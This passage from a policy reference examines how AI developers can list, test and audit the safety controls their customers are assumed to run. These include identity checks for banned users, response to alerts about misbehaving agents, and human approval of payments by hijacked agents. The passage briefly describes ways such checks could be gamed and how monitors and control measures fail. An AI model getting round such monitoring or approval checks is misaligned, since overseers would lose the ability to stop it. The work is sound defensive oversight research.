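The Alliance has since expanded the matrix and added a domain for model security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the domain has 13 controls covering areas such as the protection of model weights. The matrix now distinguishes five roles: model providers, cloud providers, application providers, AI customers, and "orchestrated service providers", which work in the layer connecting models to applications. The accounting company would be an application provider.

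The package also includes auditing guidelines and a questionnaire. According to Tripwire, a company can use the questionnaire to assess itself, or an outside evaluator can use it.

The matrix helps each company start working out which controls it is responsible for. But it covers AI systems from any vendor, so it cannot show which of a particular developer's safety claims would fail without a given control. The accounting company could implement every control assigned to application providers and still choose an interface on which the developer cannot stop an agent. If the developer included the matrix's number for each control in its own list, a customer that had already gone through an assessment would know which evidence it could reuse.

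Version 1.1 also maps its controls to other frameworks, including the EU AI Act, risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. The Alliance is extending the matrix towards the harms that frontier safety claims address. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes a Catastrophic Risk Annex that covers loss of human oversight and other large, irreversible harms, and emphasizes what companies can test in production. The annex's four phases run from June 2026 to December 2027, so customers cannot yet rely on all of it.

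### Three entries for a model behind an API

The table below is this reference's own illustration. The developer and all the numbers are invented, and its API works much like OpenAI's.

| | End-user identification | Alert handling | Approval of consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Bans delay a novice who wants help with a biological weapon by at least 25 days | Someone stops a misbehaving agent within 30 minutes of a serious alert | A hijacked agent cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day without a person's approval |
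| Access routes | The API, and any cloud that passes on user codes | API requests that the developer can monitor but not stop | The API and other companies' clouds, for agents that can make payments |
| Who runs it | The company that holds the end users' accounts | The company that operates the agent | The company that runs the payment tool, and the person who approves |
| Exact action | Check an identity document at sign-up, send one hashed code per person with every request, and refuse new accounts to blocked people | Set up a webhook for every project, and have a named person on duty whenever the agent runs | Hold any payment that is above $500, goes to a new account or takes the day's total above $5,000 until a person clicks to approve it |
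| If it is absent | The risk estimate gives no credit for banning this customer's users | The risk estimate gives the monitor no credit for limiting harm at this customer | The claim does not cover this customer's agent |
| How to check | A tester with a blocked account tries to sign up again | The developer sends a test alert without warning | A tester has the agent attempt a $501 payment without approval |
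| Expires | After 12 months, or when the sign-up process changes | After 6 months, or when the customer changes interface | After 12 months, or when the agent gets another way to pay |

The row on absence makes the list part of a safety argument rather than only advice. In the example based on the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a novice needed 20 days to get dangerous help from an unprotected assistant and 80 days from one with safeguards. If bans account for 25 of the 60 added days, a novice using a product without identity checks would need only 55 days. Because attackers can look for the weakest product, the developer might have to use 55 days in its estimate for all misuse until the customer offering that product adds the checks or loses access.

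Entries need an expiry date because both models and products change. Barrett and colleagues recommended that reviewers ask a developer how long its safety case stays valid and why. They pointed out that DeepMind would be working to give its models some of the abilities that the case relied on them lacking. They also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A customer's controls can become outdated too. If the accounting company lets its agent buy advertising with a stored credit card, a limit in the supplier payment tool no longer covers everything the agent can spend.

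### Which controls belong on the list

The auditors' test of necessity can keep the list short: would the claim still hold if the customer did nothing?

End-user identification stays on the list if the estimated risk crosses the developer's threshold when a novice needs only 55 days. Otherwise it comes off, however sensible it may be. Training the accounting company's staff to write better prompts would not be on the list, because none of the three claims depends on it.

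Whether payment approval is an assumed control depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims only that its model followed 0.1% of hidden instructions in a test, that figure is correct whether or not anyone approves payments. But a claim that agents built on the model can safely handle money probably relies on payment approval or some other limit outside the model.

The test can give the wrong answer when either of two controls is enough on its own. Suppose the company's bank also blocks all transfers beyond $5,000 a day. The claim about a hijacked agent then holds without the approval step or without the bank's limit, as long as the other is in place. A developer that removed one control at a time would conclude that the claim needs neither. It should instead consider what happens if the customer has neither control, and then require at least one.

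The test does not rule out convenient assumptions either. "Customers keep malicious users out" passes because the claim would fail without it. Reviewers therefore also have to ask whether an ordinary customer could meet the condition and what evidence there is that customers do.

### Blame and standard text

Developers could use a list of assumed controls to shift blame. If an agent emptied a customer's bank account, for example, the developer could point to an entry that the customer had never read or could not realistically follow. EN 50129 partly guards against this by telling suppliers to avoid conditions that are impossible or unreasonable to apply. An AI developer could also explain in each entry why it does not run the control itself, and not count a customer's control toward its safety claim until the customer has accepted the entry. Acceptance would show that the customer knew about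 the control, though not that the control works.

A specific list can also be used against the developer, for example if California accuses it under SB 53 of making misleading statements. If the developer keeps repeating its claim about bans after learning that 40% of public products lack the identity checks on its list, the list is evidence that it knew the claim was misleading. Today's vague wording may therefore protect developers more than a list would.

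Lists can also turn into standard text that lawyers copy from one release to the next. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes a critic with a similar complaint about the lower evaluation levels of Common Criteria: "You are testing the paperwork." Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn arguments from AI safety cases into fixed standards, because they think a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Their objection applies more to fixed entries than to a fixed format, because developers can use the same seven headings for every model and write different entries under them.

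Comparing the lists for two models can reveal boilerplate. OpenAI apparently does not run its external misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Sol, so an accurate list for Sol would not credit that monitor, unlike one for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's list might also need a stricter entry on limiting what agents can do. If both lists had the same entry on alert handling, at least one would be wrong.

### What to keep confidential

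Attackers could use a detailed list to learn which controls matter most. Some of this information is already easy to get, since anyone who signs up for a product can see whether it checks identity documents. Other details would be more useful to an attacker, such as how long blocked testers took to get back in, which behaviour is too mild to trigger an alert, and which customers have no identity checks.

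Common Criteria offers a precedent for publishing part of such a document. Vendors describe their product and its security claims in a "security target", and may publish a shortened version if the body that issues the certificate approves it. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) lets them remove confidential design details but not the assumptions, threats or security objectives, because readers need those to understand what the evaluation covered. The rule exists to protect trade secrets, but a similar division would suit AI developers.

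The developer in the illustration could publish the claim that bans delay attackers, along with the routes involved and the action customers must take. It could put the 25-day figure and the test results behind it in a confidential annex for regulators and outside reviewers. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on Astra could hold such an annex.

The annex could not contain anything customers need to run a control. EN 50129 forbids conditions that refer to documents the receiver cannot obtain, and the reason applies equally to AI. A developer with 10,000 customers also has to assume that whatever it sends them will reach attackers.

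Deciding whether to publish the share of customers that run each control is harder. If a developer published that 30% of products had no identity checks, attackers would learn that they could probably find such a product quickly. But if the developer kept the figure secret, the public could not judge how far to trust the claim about bans. The developer could give the exact figure to a regulator and publish only whether enough customers run the control for the claim to hold. The regulator would then confirm that the public statement is accurate.

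## How to test that the controls exist and work

Developers need separate tests to find out whether a safety claim depends on a control, whether deployers run it, and whether it works when they do. A developer that confuses these questions might learn that 97% of its customers have set up an address for alerts and conclude that someone would stop a runaway agent, even though nobody has tested whether anyone reads the alerts.

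### Running the evaluation without the control

A developer can test whether a safety claim depends on a control by repeating its evaluation without that control and reporting both results. Anthropic did this with one of its own safeguards when it attacked Fable 5.1 with and without its probes. The method also works for a control that deployers are assumed to maintain, if the developer can simulate the deployer's role. For example, it can approve every payment automatically to simulate a customer with no human reviewer, or leave every alert unanswered and record what the agent does next.

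In the invented entry on biological weapons, the developer would report that a novice needs 80 days with identity checks and 55 without them.

Clymer and colleagues compare an assistant with all its safeguards to a version trained to answer every request. This comparison measures the total effect of the safeguards, but not the part that depends on customers. The developer can, however, easily remove bans from the calculation by setting the time penalty for a ban to zero.

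The recalculated figure would probably be too optimistic, because the penalty gives testers a reason to work cautiously that a novice who can sign up again in a minute doesn't have. The developer would need a second, smaller test with no penalty for bans to learn how much faster people then get their answers.

Removing one control at a time also misses pairs in which either control is enough on its own. Testing every combination of five controls would take 32 runs, which is expensive with human testers. Sixteen runs would reveal any such pair: one with every control in place, five with one missing and ten with two missing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testing safeguards individually and together. It also mentions sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs that most affect a risk estimate. A developer could use this to choose which runs to do first.

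### What the developer can count from its own traffic

For some controls, the developer already holds much of the evidence about whether deployers run them.

| Assumed control | What the developer can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sending safety identifiers | Requests that carry one, and how many different identifiers each customer sends | Whether the customer checked who the person is |
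| Receiving alerts | Projects with a working alert address, and how often the customer fetches an alert's details | Whether a person read them |
| Using an interface that allows automatic stops | Agent requests on each interface | What the customer's software does after a stop |
| Human approval, or a sandbox on the customer's computers | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

The number of different identifiers matters because an engineer can pass a simple check by sending the same string with every request. If a public product sends two million requests a month under one identifier, that identifier can't be used to tell users apart.

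OpenAI could run a similar second check on alerts by counting how many customers fetch the details, since the alert message contains only an ID. OpenAI treats a delivery as successful when the customer's server replies with a standard success code, but a server can do that and then discard the message. A customer that never fetches the details has almost certainly not investigated the alert.

The developer also has to choose the right group to measure. Suppose 95% of its traffic carries identifiers. The other 5% might come from internal tools with a few known employees, or from public products that accept any email address. Only the public products matter much for a claim about bans, so the developer needs to ask customers whether strangers can sign up, then report how many of the public products send identifiers. Where requests pass through a gateway such as Vercel's, the gateway company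 could help with the count.

### Scans, attestations and audits

Controls inside the deployer's own systems need different evidence. A configuration scan is a program that compares a system's settings with the required ones. The accounting company could run one every night to confirm that its agent's sandbox blocks the open internet and that its payment service holds every payment above $500 for approval. The company could send the developer only a pass or fail result, without sharing any invoices. But a scan checks only the settings someone thought to include, so it could miss a second payment tool that an engineer added last week.

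Testers can check some controls from outside. A person or an AI agent could try to open an account on every public product with a throwaway email address, much as UpGuard found exposed Power Apps portals by guessing their web addresses. The developer would need its customers' permission, which it could get through its terms.

An attestation is a signed statement by the deployer that it runs a control. OpenAI accepts attestations in its programme for vetted security users. From June 2026, it required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection. It makes a compatible physical security key compulsory for them and checks their account's security during the application. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication, a login method designed to defeat fake login pages. OpenAI therefore has direct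 evidence about a lone researcher's login, but may have only a signed statement from a company with hundreds of users.

Attestations are cheap, but people sign statements they have not checked. An attestation is more useful if a named manager signs it, it covers exact settings on a given date, and the company loses its access if the statement is false. The developer can then pay an outside auditor to check a random sample of the deployers that signed.

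### How many deployers to audit

Suppose an auditor chooses deployers at random and all of them pass. If 5% of all deployers lacked the control, each choice would have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 59 in a row would pass is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen customers and finds no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The required sample size hardly depends on the number of customers, so 59 is enough for a developer with 1,000 customers or 100,000.

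This test is demanding because, even if the true failure rate were only 2%, all 59 deployers would pass only about 30% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 5% to 7.8%. To allow one failure and still show a rate below 5%, an auditor needs to check 93 deployers. To show a rate below 1%, the auditor needs to check 299 and find no failures.

A simple random sample also gives a hobby project the same weight as a bank. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 customers account for 80% of its traffic. A random sample of 59 customers would miss all 20 about 29% of the time. The auditor could instead choose 59 requests at random and audit the customer that sent each one. Large customers would then be selected often, and a clean result would mean that less than 5% of traffic comes from deployers without the control.

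Weighting by traffic is reasonable for accidents, which tend to increase with use. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker can choose a product that few others use. The auditor should also sample more heavily where a failure would do the most damage, such as products that anyone can join or agents that can spend money, and correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate.

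Even a well-designed sample will miss some weak deployers. If a developer has 10,000 customers, 59 clean audits are compatible with nearly 500 of them failing, and a banned user who wants a new account needs to find only one. The developer would therefore have to test identity checks in every public product or stop relying on them. Sampling is better suited to alert handling, because a deployer that ignores its alerts mostly puts itself and its own users at risk.

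### Testing in the live product

A control can exist and still fail when the deployer needs it. The invented entry on alert handling requires someone to stop a misbehaving agent within 30 minutes. Suppose the developer sends an unannounced test alert at 2:10 a.m. The customer's server acknowledges it immediately and fetches the details a minute later, but the employee on duty wakes up at 2:52 and stops the agent at 2:58. The customer took 48 minutes and failed the drill, but the developer's traffic counts would record a success.

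OpenAI provides some of what such a drill needs. Customers can send themselves test events with sample data, and OpenAI tells them to confirm that notifications reach the right team. But the customer starts the test, so its staff can know when to expect it. Counting deliveries could also mislead the developer, because OpenAI retries failed deliveries for up to 72 hours. A server that was down all weekend might still receive every alert, long after the 30 minutes had passed.

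For monitors and filters, the developer and deployer can agree on harmless test requests. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file that their products treat as a virus. An AI developer could choose a phrase that its monitor always flags as serious. The deployer could then send that phrase and check whether its software stops the agent, avoids retrying and tells someone. They need to agree on the tests beforehand because a burst of suspicious requests could get the customer suspended. They should also change the phrase regularly, or an engineer might program the product to handle only that phrase.

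The accounting company could test its payment limit by sending its agent a fake invoice for $501 that names a bank account the company owns, so the money stays with the company if the control fails.

Testing the people who approve payments takes longer. The business owner would have to catch 59 false invoices in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that she catches more than 95% of them. At one test invoice a week, that would take more than a year. A developer could finish within a week by sending one test invoice to each of 59 similar businesses, but that would measure the average across businesses, and a particular owner could still be approving everything.

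OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* includes a live test to confirm that the relaxed safeguards are on, in which a newly approved customer asks the model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The guide also tells customers to name a reviewer before their first project, but it has no test of whether their tools would refuse an unauthorised target. A customer could add this test in minutes by directing its agent to a spare server that the customer owns but has left off the approved list, and confirming that the connection fails.

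Clymer and colleagues also suggest that, before release, developers practise responding to emerging risks so that they can be confident of meeting their own deadline. If a fix would depend on customers, some customers should take part in the drill.

### Removing the dependence

Testing costs money and leaves some doubt, so it may be better for the developer to stop depending on the customer. The developer can turn the control on by default, make it a condition of access, or run the control itself.

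Safe defaults worked best in cloud services for settings that customers forgot about. OpenAI uses them in Daybreak, where approval changes nothing until an administrator turns on the relaxed safeguards for particular users or projects. When an engineer left the access level out of an API request, OpenAI used to apply the highest level available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it applies the standard safeguards.

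Making a control a condition of access is stricter, because a customer without it cannot use the model. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Cyber and says it verifies a customer's required security setup before granting access. Some of its conditions are much easier to check than others.

| Condition for using GPT-6 Cyber | How easily OpenAI can check it |
|---|---|
| The customer is a genuine business | Easily, through a verification company and its own review |
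| API requests come from approved internet addresses | Easily, because it sees where requests come from |
| Staff log in through single sign-on | Partly, because the customer runs its own sign-on system |
| Only the customer's own team uses the model, for internal work | With difficulty, because outsiders' requests can look like the team's own |
| A person stays involved in high-impact findings | With difficulty, because this happens in the customer's systems |

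The rule against outside users is valuable even though it is hard to check. If customers obey it, OpenAI only has to rely on them to identify their own employees, not strangers.

Conditions on access also shut people out. Existing individual users of Daybreak had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements or lose access. Anyone who later loses every login method and recovery key may never get the account back. The risk of being locked out may be acceptable for a model that helps write exploits, but it would be hard to justify for an email assistant.

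A developer could verify end users itself, on its own sign-up page, and tell the deployer only whether each person had passed. It could then ban a person across different deployers' products, which no single deployer can do. But the developer would hold identity documents for people who may never have wanted to deal with it, and some customers would give up at the extra step.

### Cost, privacy and small firms

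| Method | Main cost | Privacy | Burden on a firm with five employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from traffic | Low, and the developer pays | Needs no stored conversations | Very low |
| Configuration scan | Writing and updating the scanner | Reveals settings | Low if the developer supplies it |
| Attestation | Low | Reveals little | A few hours a year |
| Sampled audit | High for each deployer | The auditor may see logs and personal data | High if chosen |
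| Live drill | Moderate | Little risk with fake data | Someone has to respond, perhaps at night |
| Default | Engineering work by the developer | Depends on the control | Low |
| Condition of access | Checking customers and losing some of them | May require identity documents | Sometimes too high to meet |

Auditing every deployer would be impractical. If each audit took two working days, auditing 59 deployers would take 118 days, but auditing 10,000 would take about 90 person-years. A thorough review takes much longer. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single safety case.

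Zero data retention still allows much of this measurement. A developer can count the requests that carry an identifier and store nothing else. Misuse spread across many requests is harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. Its answer is Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. This system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI now generally requires this system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention.

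Anthropic initially retained prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, so customers could not use those models with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company began withdrawing this requirement in September after businesses objected. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

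This arrangement improves privacy, but it may add another control that is assumed to work, because later investigations could depend on customers keeping the records intact. Anthropic could test whether a customer is keeping them by asking for a record that Anthropic knows should exist.

Audits of deployers raise privacy concerns because the auditor may need to read logs about end users. The auditor could record every instance of human access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter, as Anthropic does with the data it retains.

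Small firms would benefit most from software that automates the work, such as a website template that sends identifiers. The developer could also pay for the audits it orders, since its safety claim relies on the results.

### When failures should reopen the claim

Developers should decide which failure rate would undermine a claim before they collect the data, when they are less tempted to choose a convenient number. In the earlier hypothetical example, risk was 1 + 49s, where s is the share of misuse attempts that reach deployers without the control, so risk crossed the threshold of 5 when s was about 8%.

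If attackers favour deployers without the control four to one over others with the same amount of traffic, the risk would cross the threshold when those deployers handled only about 2.2% of ordinary traffic. The developer might therefore reopen the claim whenever it could not show that this share was below 2%. Showing that takes 149 randomly chosen requests, all from deployers that pass. A sample of 59 would be too small to rule out a failure rate twice as high as the claim allows.

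The developer also has to check often enough. The example safety case sets a one-month deadline for correcting a dangerous deployment, but that is of little use if audits are annual and a failure can go unnoticed for most of a year. The developer could count traffic daily and run an extra audit if, for example, the share of public products that send identifiers fell by five percentage points.

Some events should prompt a review whatever the failure rate, such as an incident that got past the control or a change in who can use the model. For example, Astra's system card reported test results with safeguards relaxed under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI now says in its overview of the programme that Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, and that customers need the more restricted Daybreak Red to relax them. The change reduces the risk from Blue customers, but a safety claim based on the old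 arrangement would need updating.

Reopening a claim also needs to have consequences. The developer could stop counting the control and publish the weaker result, which in the example is 55 days instead of 80. If the claim no longer held at 55 days, the developer would have to move the failing deployers to a more restricted version of the model or suspend their access until they passed.

### What existing guidance covers

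The main guidance on testing safeguards is for developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute considers it valuable to state assumptions, and recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also covers safeguards that keep attackers from getting access. A developer could include its customers' identity checks in its list of safeguards, but none of the steps involves checking a deployer.

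The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and monitoring end users may also be relevant to companies configuring their own deployments. It suggests that developers might require users with special access to follow good security practices, but does not explain how to check that they do. Its report does not cover third-party assessments. It mentions an Anthropic report on Claude 4 that sets out operating requirements for keeping the safeguards effective. A developer could use the same format for customer requirements.

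*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception at the highest. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and the findings would lapse automatically when key assumptions no longer hold.

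These audits would not cover companies that only deploy other companies' models. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because improving one model benefits many products built on it. They also argue that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model. They expect separate assessments of how AI systems behave in particular high-risk settings, but do not design them.

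To confirm that the model a developer sells is the one it tested, Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, suggests publishing an identifying code for each deployed version and recording the system card's tests in secure hardware (*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, 2026). This would show which model a deployer uses, but not which instructions, filters or approval steps the deployer uses with it.

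An audit of the developer could check deployers' controls indirectly. If a developer claimed that at least 98% of its traffic came from deployers with a certain control, the auditor could ask for the traffic counts, the sampling method and the results of drills that tested the control, then repeat some of the drills. Deployers' contracts would have to permit the drills. If the developer had no evidence for the 98% figure, the auditor could at least report that the claim was unverified.
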